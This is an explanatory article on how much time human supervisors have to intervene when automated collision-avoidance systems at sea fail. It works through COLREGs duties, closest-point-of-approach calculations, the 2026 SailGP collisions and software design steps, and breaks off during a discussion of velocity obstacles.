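# Human supervision of automated collision avoidance at sea, and when it becomes too slow to help

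## How ships avoid collisions and what a human supervisor does

Automated collision avoidance at sea uses software to detect other vessels, judge whether there is a risk of collision, and propose or carry out a change of course or speed. A human supervisor, on board or ashore, watches the software or stands by, and takes over if it fails. The equipment ranges from the radar that large ships must carry, which computes how close two ships will pass, to systems that steer a boat with nobody on board.

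Safety is one motive for building such systems. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. These estimates leave out the collisions people prevented, so they do not show how safe a ship would be with less human attention.

People and software must follow the same traffic rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs). These rules are a treaty and apply to every vessel on the high seas, from yachts to tankers.

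### One crossing encounter

For example, a container ship might be heading north and a tanker heading west, both under engine power, in open sea on a clear day. Their courses meet, and the tanker is off the container ship's starboard (right-hand) bow.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (U.S. Coast Guard, *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). On the container ship, this is the job of the officer of the watch, who is in charge of the bridge. Suppose the first sign of the tanker is a radar echo. One echo gives the tanker's distance and direction but not its course, so the radar's tracking function needs a series of echoes to work that out. According to *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, British guidance for watchkeepers updated in 2024, an automatic tracker can take up to three minutes to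 reach full accuracy, and acting sooner may carry more risk.

The tracker uses the series to compute the closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which the two vessels will be nearest if neither changes course or speed. The DCPA is the distance between them at that point, and the TCPA is the time until they reach it. A DCPA near zero and a TCPA of fifteen minutes mean the vessels will collide in fifteen minutes unless at least one of them changes course or speed.

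These figures are less exact than they look. Errors in the ship's own heading or speed affect them, and at close quarters the true passing distance may be almost zero while the display shows a larger one. If the tanker turns, the tracker takes time to register it. Officers therefore also watch the tanker's compass bearing. Under Rule 7, they must assume a risk of collision if that bearing does not appreciably change as the tanker approaches, or if there is any doubt.

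A second source of information is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast of a vessel's identity, position and movement. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems*, sets on large ships report position every 2 to 10 seconds under way, while the simpler sets common on small craft report less often and at lower power. According to the Government of Canada's *How does the Automatic Identification System work on board ships?*, international law requires AIS on passenger ships of any size, on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's volume) on international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. Many yachts and fishing boats carry none, and a master may switch a set off. For these reasons, the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) tells officers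 to base avoidance decisions primarily on what they see and on radar. AIS also gives course and speed over the ground, whereas the COLREGs call for movement through the water, and the two differ in a current.

Next the officer has to decide what kind of encounter this is, because the duties depend on it:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out to the side) must keep clear.
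- **Head-on (Rule 14).** When two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both turn to starboard.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The power-driven vessel with the other on its own starboard side gives way, and avoids passing ahead if it can.

The container ship has the tanker to starboard, so it is the give-way vessel. Rule 16 calls for "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, the action should also come "in ample time" and be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. The rule discourages a series of small changes, and it provides for slowing down or stopping if the officer needs more time to assess the situation. Here, a large turn to starboard takes the container ship behind the tanker. The officer then keeps checking until the tanker is past and clear.

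Some officers instead agree by radio how to pass each other. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against this because talking uses up time, and the officers may misunderstand each other or agree on something the rules forbid. It cites a 2014 case in which a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea, with very little traffic nearby, after their officers had used the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre that the rules forbid.

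Rule 17 sets out three stages for the tanker, which is the stand-on vessel. At first it must keep its course and speed, so that the container ship can predict its movement. Once it becomes apparent that the container ship is not taking appropriate action, the tanker may manoeuvre by itself, though if possible it should not turn to port (left) for a vessel on its own port side. Finally, when the ships are so close that the container ship alone can no longer prevent the collision, the tanker must take whatever action will help most. This stage begins once the container ship has passed its last effective manoeuvre, the latest turn or speed change that would still avoid the collision.

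In the first stage, the tanker holds its course whether its software has detected the container ship and is correctly standing on, or has failed to detect it. The supervisor needs some other sign, such as a marked target on the display, to tell the two cases apart.

These roles do not apply in fog, because Rules 11 to 18 cover only vessels in sight of one another. Under Rule 19, each ship that detects another by radar alone must assess whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time.

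### Why "ample time" is hard to turn into software

The COLREGs contain few numbers, which makes them hard to program. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system for autonomous surface vehicles, attributes this difficulty to the rules having been written for human operators. A program needs a numerical threshold wherever the rules use "ample", "early" or "safe distance". It must also handle Rule 2, which requires the precautions called for by "the ordinary practice of seamen" and allows departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

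Designers fill the gaps themselves. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) turns the give-way duty into a timed formula. Once an encounter has lasted a set period, the vessel must manoeuvre within a second set period and remove the collision risk within twice that second period. A computer can check exactly whether the vessel meets these limits, but they reflect the designer's reading of "early". In Eriksen and colleagues' software, one layer holds course when the vessel is the stand-on vessel. For the later stages of Rule 17, another layer, which looks less far ahead, manoeuvres once the other vessel has come close enough.

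Experienced navigators do not agree on a number either. *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, an online survey of practitioners, asked at what distance they would begin an evasive manoeuvre. Answers differed between groups by up to 2 nautical miles, and more experienced navigators were less consistent. When the researchers simulated a passenger ship that followed the stated distances, it passed less than half a mile from the other vessel in several scenarios. Officers who know the rules can also break them. In one exercise, described in The Nautical Institute's *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?*, every officer scored full marks on questions about give-way and stand-on duties, yet some had turned to port in breach of Rule 17 and believed the turn appropriate.

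Even the type of encounter can be disputed. On 13 March 2021 the bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided before dawn off southern Greece. In *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited*, Lord Justice Foxton (2026) recounts the trial judge's finding that a risk of collision existed 22 minutes before impact, when the ships were 8.7 nautical miles apart. The *Kiveli* was then 4.9 degrees to starboard of dead ahead as seen from the *Afina I*, and the ships' headings were 7 degrees short of exactly opposite. If the encounter was head-on, both ships had to turn to starboard, but if it was a crossing, the *Afina I* had to give way and the *Kiveli* had to hold its course.

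The *Kiveli*'s owners argued that the ships were crossing, using a fixed angle for "nearly ahead" that they derived from the technical specification of ships' sidelights. The Court of Appeal rejected that angle because Rule 14 contains no such figure, whereas Rule 13 specifies 22.5 degrees. A programmer still has to choose an angle. Eriksen and colleagues took theirs from earlier court decisions, and *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on monitoring autonomous vessels in real time, uses a wider sector. At the ships' position 22 minutes before the collision, the encounter counts as head-on under some of these limits and as a crossing under others.

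| Limit for "head-on" | Where it comes from | Result for the *Afina I* |
|---|---|---|
| Other ship within 3° of dead ahead | *Kiveli*'s owners; rejected on appeal | Crossing |
| Other ship within about 5° of dead ahead | Nautical adviser to the trial judge | Head-on |
| Courses within 6° of exactly opposite | Eriksen and colleagues | Crossing |
| Other ship within 10° of dead ahead | *Staying on Spec* | Head-on |

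So two programs could each apply their own version of the rules correctly and still call for different actions from the same two ships. A supervisor who does not know which limit the software uses may mistake a correct manoeuvre for a fault, or a fault for a correct manoeuvre.

Both ships had enough time to avoid this collision. The *Kiveli*'s chief officer had begun to take note of the other ship 31 minutes before impact. The *Kiveli* then edged to port in small steps, and its bridge missed a warning light from the *Afina I* because nobody was keeping a proper lookout. The trial judge found that the *Afina I* should have turned thirteen and a half minutes before impact, but it only began a slow turn about eight minutes after that. With about two minutes left, the *Kiveli* turned hard to port. Without that turn, the ships would have missed each other. The judge put 80% of the blame on the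 *Kiveli*, whose port turn was wrong under either reading of the encounter. An early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and a late intervention can itself cause a collision.

### Three roles for the person

Automation changes what the person on watch is doing when trouble starts. With decision support, software warns or recommends and the person acts. This is already normal on crewed ships, where the radar on those of 10,000 gross tonnage or more must be able to track at least 40 targets and let the officer simulate a manoeuvre before making it. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship-classification society ABS, places such advisory functions among the first steps towards autonomy. The officer is still handling the encounter and may spot by eye what the software misses.

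Under supervised autonomy, the software acts by itself while a person watches continuously and can override it. For most of a voyage, nothing needs a response. In the remaining role, the person goes for long periods without watching. The automation runs the ship and alerts someone when it needs help, so the arrangement depends on the alert coming early enough.

The same automated system can need different amounts of human supervision, as Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) illustrate with an ordinary autopilot in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships). When the sea is known to be empty for some time ahead, the officer can leave the autopilot alone. Among obstacles, the officer must watch it constantly because it will hold its course even if something is in the way. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm in good time,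 the officer is free again until the alarm sounds. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer this on-call arrangement to having one operator constantly watch one ship on which almost nothing happens, provided the automation can keep the ship safe for longer than the person needs to take over. The automation must therefore detect when it is approaching its limits, which is harder than steering.

The supervisor may work from a remote operations centre, a control room from which people monitor or steer vessels elsewhere. The centre is usually ashore, but it can also be on a crewed vessel under the definition that Zhang and colleagues quote from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when needed. Remote supervision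 covers two of the roles above: a "backup" operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a "passive-control" operator waits for a request from the system.

The IMO's scale mixes what people do with where they are. Its four degrees run from a crewed ship with decision support, through remotely controlled ships with and without seafarers on board, to a fully autonomous ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that location matters only because it changes how long a person may need to respond.

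Current projects fall at different points in this range. In 2023, the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the ASKO project's vessels were confined to set areas, mostly in sheltered national waters, and even there the automation had limits that human help did not remove. The supervisor of an uncrewed boat, whether watching continuously or waiting to be called, depends entirely on sensors and a data link. Such boats can also be fast. The *Telemetron*, the Norwegian craft for which Eriksen and colleagues designed their software, can run with or without a crew at up to 18 metres per second, which covers a nautical mile in under two minutes.

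Kei sees the industry moving away from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. The IMO adopted a non-mandatory safety code for such operation in May 2026. Kei also finds that developers have paid too little attention to how people will supervise these systems and intervene. A person in any of the three roles has only the time between the moment someone could first recognise a developing collision and the last moment at which a manoeuvre would still prevent it. In that time, the person has to notice the problem, understand it and take control, and the ship has to respond.

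## How speed and distance set the time available

There may be ten minutes to notice a developing collision and act on it when two cargo ships meet in open sea, but only four seconds when two racing catamarans meet. The calculation starts from the closest point of approach (CPA) figures on the radar display, which show where the vessels are heading but not how much room they need to turn.

### Calculating the closest point of approach

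The standard calculation treats both vessels as points moving in straight lines at constant speed. Let r be the relative position, an arrow from one's own ship to the other vessel. Let v be the relative velocity, which is the other vessel's velocity minus one's own. After a time t, the other vessel lies at r + vt, and the square of its distance is:

|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

The bars mean the length of an arrow. To get r·v, the dot product, multiply the eastward parts of the two arrows, multiply the northward parts, and add the results. It is negative while the vessels approach each other. The squared distance is smallest when its rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. Solving for t gives the time to the closest point, and putting that time back into r + vt gives the distance there:

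TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

Suppose the container ship heading north and the tanker heading west both make 15 knots (nautical miles per hour), and the tanker is 3.75 miles east and 3.75 miles north of the container ship. Then r is (3.75, 3.75) and v is (−15, −15), so r·v is −112.5 and |v|² is 450. TCPA is 15 minutes and DCPA is zero, so the ships are on a collision course. If the tanker starts one mile further north, TCPA becomes 17 minutes and DCPA about 0.7 miles, and the tanker passes ahead of the container ship.

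If two ships have the same course and speed, v is zero and the first formula fails. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) sets TCPA to zero in that case, since the distance between the ships never changes. It also gives DCPA a plus or minus sign to show on which side the other vessel will pass. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point.

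An alarm also needs thresholds. The software in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats another ship as a threat only if the ships are getting closer, their distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is below a set radius, and they will reach that point within a set look-ahead time. A longer look-ahead time gives the supervisor an earlier warning, but it also flags more ships that would have passed safely.

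### From closest approach to time available

TCPA overstates the time a person has, because on a collision course it runs until the impact itself. Eriksen and colleagues therefore also calculate the time until the distance first drops below a critical value. Their software uses this point to decide when to enter an emergency state, because at closer range its normal planning layer may struggle to find a useful manoeuvre. For two vessels heading straight at each other, the same idea gives a working estimate:

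time available = (recognition distance − distance needed to manoeuvre) ÷ closing speed

The recognition distance is how far apart the vessels are when a person or the software could first tell that a collision is developing. The distance needed to manoeuvre is how far apart they must still be when a manoeuvre begins for it to be effective. The closing speed is how fast the gap shrinks. It is the sum of the two speeds when vessels meet head-on, and the difference between them when one overtakes the other on the same course.

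The three head-on encounters below are illustrative. Their distances are plausible round numbers and do not come from measurements.

| Encounter | Closing speed | Recognised at | Needed to manoeuvre | TCPA at recognition | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ships at 15 knots each | 30 knots | 6 nautical miles | 1 nautical mile | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Ferry at 35 knots, small boat at 5 knots | 40 knots | 0.5 nautical miles | 0.15 nautical miles | 45 seconds | about 32 seconds |
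| Two foiling yachts at 90 km/h each | 180 km/h (50 metres per second) | 300 metres | 100 metres | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |

Late recognition reduces the time available by a larger proportion than it reduces the distance. If the ferry's crew recognise the small boat at 0.3 miles instead of 0.5, the recognition distance falls by 40%, but the time for noticing and deciding falls by 57%, to under 14 seconds, because the turn still needs the same room. Higher speed has a similar effect. Doubling both speeds would halve the time if the manoeuvre took no more room, but a faster vessel usually covers more water while it turns, so the time usually falls by more than half.

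Recognition can also come well after detection. A radar tracker may need three minutes to reach full accuracy, and in that time two ships closing at 30 knots cover 1.5 miles. A ship first detected at 6 miles may therefore not be tracked accurately until it is 4.5 miles away, which leaves seven minutes instead of ten. To track the small boat accurately at half a mile, the ferry's radar would have to detect it at 2.5 miles.

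### The last effective manoeuvre

The distance needed to manoeuvre is the hardest of the three quantities to know in advance. A large ship continues along its old path for some distance after the rudder is turned, and that distance depends on the ship's size, speed and loading. Montewka, Goerlandt and Kujala use a model of ship motion to calculate a "minimum distance to collision", the critical separation for two ships that meet. It varies with the type of ship, the angle at which the courses cross and the bearing of one ship from the other. *Determination of the dynamic critical maneuvering area in an encounter* adds the forces of the water on the hull at different rudder angles, and proposes the result as an indicator to support decisions on the bridge. A fixed alarm distance will therefore be too short for some encounters and needlessly long for others.

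Each manoeuvre also has its own deadline. A hard turn may still work when it is too late to slow down, but a ship or a shoal to starboard may rule out the turn. *A ship domain based method of determining action distances for evasive manoeuvres* (2018) describes a method for finding the last moment at which a particular manoeuvre can still succeed. The method combines the ship's handling with its "domain", the area of water that a navigator wants to keep free of other vessels. Keeping the domain clear requires an earlier turn than avoiding contact, so two systems that define success differently can show different deadlines for the same encounter.

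The stand-on vessel loses time at the start of the encounter, because Rule 17 makes it hold its course at first. On the crossing courses described above, the ships close at about 21 knots. A ship that is free to act from 6 miles and needs 1 mile to manoeuvre has 14 minutes. If the stand-on ship cannot tell until 3 miles that the other is failing to give way, it has less than six minutes. *The Determination of a Minimum Critical Distance for Avoiding Action* argues that the stand-on ship's officer should know beforehand the earliest moment at which the rules permit action and the distance at which the ship's own manoeuvre will no longer be enough to avoid a collision. A stand-on ship that waits past that distance is likely to share the blame.

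In *A COLREG-compliant ship collision alert system for stand-on vessels*, Du and colleagues (2020) criticise existing work on collision alerts for ignoring whether a ship must stand on or give way. An alert timed for the give-way ship could prompt a stand-on ship to turn while the other ship is still relying on it to hold its course.

### What shortens the time further

Small boats are hard to detect early. Fibreglass and wood reflect radar weakly, and echoes from waves, called sea clutter, can hide a weak target. Turning up the filter that suppresses clutter may remove the boat's echo too. If the boat also carries no AIS, there may be no reliable sign of it until a lookout or camera picks it out at short range.

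When a target changes course, the earlier CPA figures become worthless, and the time available runs from when the turn becomes recognisable. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) tries to anticipate such changes by jointly predicting the tracks of neighbouring vessels from their recent movements. In one demonstration, the method flagged two vessels predicted to pass 226 metres apart in 101.6 minutes. Over that period, a vessel making 10 knots on a course one degree off the prediction would end up about 550 metres from its predicted position, so a warning that early is a good reason to watch a vessel but a poor basis for choosing a manoeuvre.

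Remote operation adds data-link delay, because the operator sees the scene late and the command takes time to reach the vessel. An illustrative total delay of two seconds would hardly matter in a ten-minute encounter, but it would use up about 6% of the ferry's 32 seconds and half of the yachts' four. The remaining time has to cover the operator's takeover time, which researchers have measured in simulators.

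### Collisions in SailGP racing

In SailGP, a professional league, national teams race identical 15-metre catamarans called F50s on short courses close to shore. Hydrofoils (underwater wings) lift the hulls out of the water. *SailGP racing league drafts Oracle Cloud technology advances* (Zeichick, 2025), an article published by the league's technology supplier, reports that the fastest F50 had reached 102 km/h by 2025. Each boat has up to six expert sailors already at the controls, so nobody has to take over from automation. F50 collisions show that even an alert crew can do little when only seconds remain to react.

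On 17 January 2026, about 90 seconds into the first race of the season near Perth, the Swiss boat sliced off part of the New Zealand boat's stern. According to *SailGP* (Gladwell, 2026), a news report on the aftermath, the Swiss at first had to keep clear because their boat was on the windward side. They then gybed, turning the stern through the wind. Their new tack gave them right of way, so the New Zealanders had to avoid them.

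The boats hit about four seconds after the gybe, or sooner according to Peter Burling, the New Zealand driver. Gladwell also gives a closing speed of 33 knots with five boat lengths (75 metres) left. That speed is only a rough figure, which generative AI calculated from the umpires' tracking data, but closing 75 metres at 33 knots would take a little over four seconds.

Burling said his crew had a good view of the Swiss boat and tried to match its turn as fast as they could. The Swiss boat's course and the crew's own duty both changed at the last moment. An emergency gybe may still have been possible, but it would probably have dropped the boat off its foils and lost it places. The impact was about a metre from where Burling stood. The umpires, who follow the races from west London on video and tracking software, penalised New Zealand. In RNZ's *Shaken Black Foils skipper Peter Burling raises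 concerns about SailGP fleet safety* (2026), Burling maintained that the crew had done everything they could.

The Auckland collision on 14 February left even less room for a decision. According to SailGP's technical review (2026), the New Zealand boat reached about 90 km/h some 15 seconds after the start of the third race, with the French close behind at about 86 km/h. A gust made the New Zealand boat accelerate and rise until one foil broke through the surface. The boat slid sideways, turned sharply towards the wind and slowed abruptly in front of the French, who hit it. A hearing found that the French had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the collision. According to RNZ's *New Zealand SailGP team open up on 'traumatic' crash in Auckland* (2026), a New Zealand sailor suffered compound fractures in both legs, and a French sailor went to hospital with abdominal injuries.

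If the two boats were on roughly the same course just before the slide, a closest point of approach (CPA) calculation would have given no warning, because the faster boat was in front and the gap was growing. Once the leading boat had turned across the other's path and lost its speed, the French boat was closing at up to 86 km/h, or 24 metres per second, which is fast enough to cover 50 metres in about two seconds.

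The New Zealanders could not steer out of it either. The crew member controlling the foils was still making inputs during the slide, but SailGP's engineers believe the boat could not have come down in time. They found no mechanical or software failure. Gladwell reported that Burling had told reporters a few days earlier that a limit in the foil system "drastically escalated the situation". Both accounts can be true if the limit worked as designed but the design did not suit that moment.

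Nearby boats also limit the manoeuvres a driver can make. The Italian boat spun out at high speed the next day, but no other boat was close enough to hit. Gladwell (2026), in *SailGP faces the reality of being F1 on the water*, quotes its driver, Phil Robertson, on the only two remedies once an F50 begins to heel too far: turning towards the wind or away from it. With boats on both sides, a driver can do neither, so the last chance for an effective manoeuvre may have passed by the time the driver starts to lose control.

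A third collision, in New York on 31 May, had more to do with lookout. *The New York Sail Grand Prix Start Collision* (Jardine, 2026) describes the Brazilian boat approaching the start line at over 60 km/h among boats averaging 30 to 40 km/h. The American crew seemed unaware of it to leeward, the side away from the wind. As the Italians turned towards the wind, the gap closed and the Brazilians hit both boats. The speed difference was only about 20 to 30 km/h, far below the closing speeds at Perth, and an earlier look to leeward might have given the Americans time to act.

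### Camera warnings and changes to the racing

SailGP had already tested automated help in 2024, when it tried two AI cameras at events in San Francisco, Bermuda and New York. One was on the American boat and the other on a mark (a buoy that boats must round). Broadcast, a trade magazine, reported that the system could warn crews of a collision or capsize and predict a boat's position within 30 seconds from its hull angle, relative speed and distance to other boats. The league's technology chief hoped to have cameras on all 11 boats by the start of the next season. Broadcast called the trial a success but gave no rate of missed dangers or false alarms.

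At 90 km/h, an F50 covers 750 metres in thirty seconds, and the opening leg at Auckland was only 500 metres long. Thirty seconds before the collision there, the race had not started. To predict the crash that early, the system would have had to predict the gust and the foil breaking the surface. At Perth, it would have had to predict the Swiss crew's decision to gybe. A shorter forecast would be easier to get right, but it would leave the crew only a few seconds to take in the warning and respond.

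The cameras seem to have been used later for television. SVG Europe's *SailGP Season 5* describes four AI-enabled cameras on the marks in 2025 as a way to bring viewers closer to the action. Zeichick's article also describes the mark cameras as a source of broadcast footage and does not mention collision warnings.

Since the 2026 collisions, the league has mostly changed the conditions under which people race:

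- **Licences.** SailGP announced a licence for F50 sailors two days before the Auckland crash. As the league's Michaella McCloskey explains in an interview by Schmidt (2026), in *An interview with Michaella McCloskey about SailGP's F50 license program*, a driver needs 15 hours on the water and five in a simulator for a full licence. A panel awards demerit points for unsafe conduct after the event, and 15 points bring a suspension.
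- **Smaller groups.** The day after the Auckland crash, SailGP split the remaining 11 boats into groups of five and six to thin out traffic at the start and around the marks. It used groups again at Halifax in June. In July it extended them to all qualifying races for the rest of the season, as Gladwell reported.
- **Lookout.** Russell Coutts, the league's chief executive, blamed the New York crash mainly on poor lookout. In Scuttlebutt Sailing News' *SailGP* (2026), he promised steps to make teams keep one, without saying what they would be.
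- **Protection in a crash.** According to SAIL's *Racing collisions raise questions*, the league was also considering air bags and Kevlar straps to stop one hull from piercing another.

The groups seem set to continue. *SailGP's proposed 2027 format explained* (Live Sail Die, early December 2026) described a plan to divide 14 teams into groups and tiers, with four boats in each final. *SailGP new race formats confirmed*, which Live Sail Die published the same day, described the new formats as confirmed.

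Smaller groups mean fewer encounters and more room to escape, so they are the right remedy for the problem Robertson described. But they do not add time once two boats are on a collision course at full speed. With only three serious collisions in the first half of the season, a comparison with the second half cannot show how much the smaller groups helped.

### Collision warning on ocean racers

Foiling yachts that race across oceans are usually far from each other, and many have only one person on board, who must sometimes sleep. SAIL notes that two recent collisions between IMOCAs, a class of large ocean racers, came shortly after race starts, the only time these boats need to sail close together. Out at sea, the danger is more often a fishing boat, a container or a log.

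SEA.AI sells a camera system for this purpose. Its article *Collision Avoidance System on the Route du Rhum*, about a solo race from France to Guadeloupe, describes ordinary and thermal cameras at the masthead and software that compares their images with a database of objects. The company says that half the boats in the race's two leading classes carried the system. It claims that the racing model can identify a buoy or a person up to 150 metres ahead, and that a heavier model for ships and motorboats can do so at 700 metres.

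A yacht travelling at 25 knots, for example, covers 150 metres in about 12 seconds. If it needs 50 metres to steer around the object, the skipper has about eight seconds to react after the earliest possible alarm. With the same allowance, the 700-metre range would give about 50 seconds. Even if the maker's figures are right, the racing model leaves little time for someone asleep below deck to get up, find the object and steer.

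The evidence that the system works is mainly skippers' stories. Romain Attanasio, who had used it for three years, credits its alarm with saving him from two trawlers only 50 metres away that he had not spotted on AIS. His account leaves out his speed and when the alarm sounded, so we cannot tell how much time the system gave him. The maker's article also has no figures for missed objects or false alarms.

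False alarms occur. In Vision Systems Design's *Nautitech, Sea.AI GmbH Adding Machine Vision Safety Features to Seafaring Sailboats*, a company representative gives seagulls as an example and explains that the skipper must judge whether an alert matters. The product is therefore decision support, and judging the alert takes up some of the same few seconds the skipper has to react. At the time of the race, SEA.AI described a link to the autopilot only as a future possibility. Such a link could let the boat steer itself around an object if the skipper failed to react in time.

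## What collision-avoidance software does, step by step

Software that steers a vessel clear of others has to do the same work as the officer of the watch. Designers usually split this work into a chain of modules, each passing its results to the next. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) describes three broad modules: situational awareness, collision avoidance and action control. The table divides the chain into smaller steps.

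| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar echoes, AIS reports, camera images, laser (lidar) measurements | A list of vessels with their positions, courses and speeds |
| Predict | The list of vessels | The path each vessel will probably follow |
| Assess risk | Predicted paths and the vessel's own route | The vessels that will come too close, and when |
| Classify | Bearings, courses and speeds | The duty towards each vessel under the COLREGs |
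| Choose a manoeuvre | Duties, charts and the vessel's own handling | A new course or speed |
| Execute | The new course or speed | Rudder and engine commands |
| Check | Fresh sensor data | A decision to continue, change the plan or return to the route |

An error early in the chain affects every later step, and the later modules often have no means of detecting it.

### Detecting and tracking

Near a quay, the software has to separate boats from land. Trackers commonly do this with a mask, a map of areas where they ignore all echoes. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) describes two problems this can cause for an autonomous ferry. If the map is imprecise, the ferry starts tracking a kayak beside the dock later than it could. If the map includes a moored boat as part of the dock, the ferry may fail to detect that boat when the boat moves into its path.

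The software can also make the opposite error and create duplicate tracks. It has to recognise when a radar echo and an AIS report come from the same ship. If the two positions differ too much, the software lists one ship twice, and the vessel running it may manoeuvre to avoid a ship that does not exist. A looser matching rule produces fewer duplicates but may merge two real ships into one track.

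Bad weather makes radar measurements less accurate. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, model how rain and fog weaken a radar echo. In their model, the error in measured distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling a vessel's distance therefore quadruples the error, and rain or fog increases it further by weakening the echo.

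Løvoll and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on the manoeuvre by adding random errors to the other ship's position and running each encounter 1,000 times per error level. In a crossing encounter, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect information to about 330 metres once the typical error reached 8 metres. In a head-on encounter, it fell less, from 374 to about 365 metres at errors above 15 metres. Passing distances also varied more from run to run, and the ship changed course more often.

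Even with perfect information, the software made about seven course changes of more than 10 degrees in the crossing encounter. Løvoll and colleagues attribute this to a probable weakness in the algorithm. Another ship's officer would have trouble working out what such a vessel was going to do, which is why Rule 8 calls for one large change. The simulations used calm, open water and a vessel that was always on the list, so they provide little evidence about boats that the sensors miss altogether.

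### Predicting paths and assessing risk

The simplest prediction, like the CPA calculation, assumes that every vessel will keep its present course and speed. This is often good enough for a short time in open water, but it fails when the other vessel turns, even if the rules require the turn.

Assuming that every vessel will obey the COLREGs is no safer. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions, which found that breaches of these rules were the largest contributing factor. So a prediction that assumes compliance is likely to be wrong in the encounters where accuracy matters most.

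The software next decides which vessels are a threat. If it only compares DCPA and TCPA with thresholds, it can miss a vessel that approaches slowly. Suppose a faster ship is 0.67 nautical miles behind on a collision course, closing at 2 knots. TCPA is 20 minutes, so an alarm set to sound when TCPA falls to 10 minutes does not sound yet. The other ship will be within half a mile in five minutes, and only a third of a mile away when the alarm sounds.

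*Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* gives the condition that closes this gap. If the closest point lies beyond the look-ahead time, the software must also check how far apart the vessels will be at the end of that time. The paper also shows that when measurements are uncertain, software that calculates the possible ranges of DCPA and TCPA separately may combine a distance and a time that could never occur in the same encounter.

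### Classifying the encounter

Designers use different angles to define a head-on encounter, as the *Kiveli* case showed, and those angles vary more widely than the limits compared there. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) uses a sector of 11.25 degrees on either side of dead ahead. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro) accepts courses within 22.5 degrees of exactly opposite and sets a separate limit on the bearing.

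Software also needs a set distance at which the rules begin to apply, and this setting can change which way the ship turns. In one of Johansen and colleagues' head-on simulations, the ship turned to port because the other vessel was still too far away for the software to apply the rules. The port turn kept the ship closer to its route and away from shallow water. A supervisor who thought the rules already applied would have thought the ship was turning the wrong way.

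Encounters with several vessels at once are harder still, because the steering rules describe encounters between two. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel on its port side while giving way to another on its starboard side. Even if the software classifies both encounters correctly, the ship may be unable to fulfil both duties. The software then has to rank them or apply the exception in Rule 2 for immediate danger.

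One popular way around this problem is to draw a larger keep-out area on the side where passing would break the rules. This handles several vessels without an explicit choice between duties, but Eriksen and colleagues point out that the software can still make a forbidden manoeuvre if it turns wide enough to go around the area. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a 2026 review, lists translating the COLREGs into algorithms as a continuing challenge.

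### Velocity obstacles

Once the software has identified which vessels are a threat, it has to choose a manoeuvre. One method is to calculate every combination of course and speed that would lead to a collision, a set called the velocity obstacle, and then choose from the remaining combinations.

The test uses r and v from the CPA calculation, except that v now has a different value for each velocity the ship might choose. If R is the smallest acceptable distance between the vessels, a choice belongs to the velocity obstacle if, at some time t from now on:

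|r + vt| ≤ R

For vessels still more than R apart, this is the same as requiring TCPA > 0 and DCPA ≤ R. Both conditions are necessary because DCPA can also be small for vessels that have already passed each other.

The earlier example of the container ship and the tanker, which will collide in 15 minutes if neither acts, shows how it works. If R is 1 nautical mile and the container ship could change its velocity instantly, some of its options would be:

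| Container ship's choice | DCPA (nautical miles) | In the velocity obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0 | Yes |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 0.46 | Yes |
| Turn 20° to starboard | 0.92 | Yes |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.37 | No, passes behind the tanker |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.37 | No, passes ahead of the tanker |
| Slow to 12 knots | 0.59 | Yes |
| Slow to 10 knots | 1.04 | No, passes behind the tanker |

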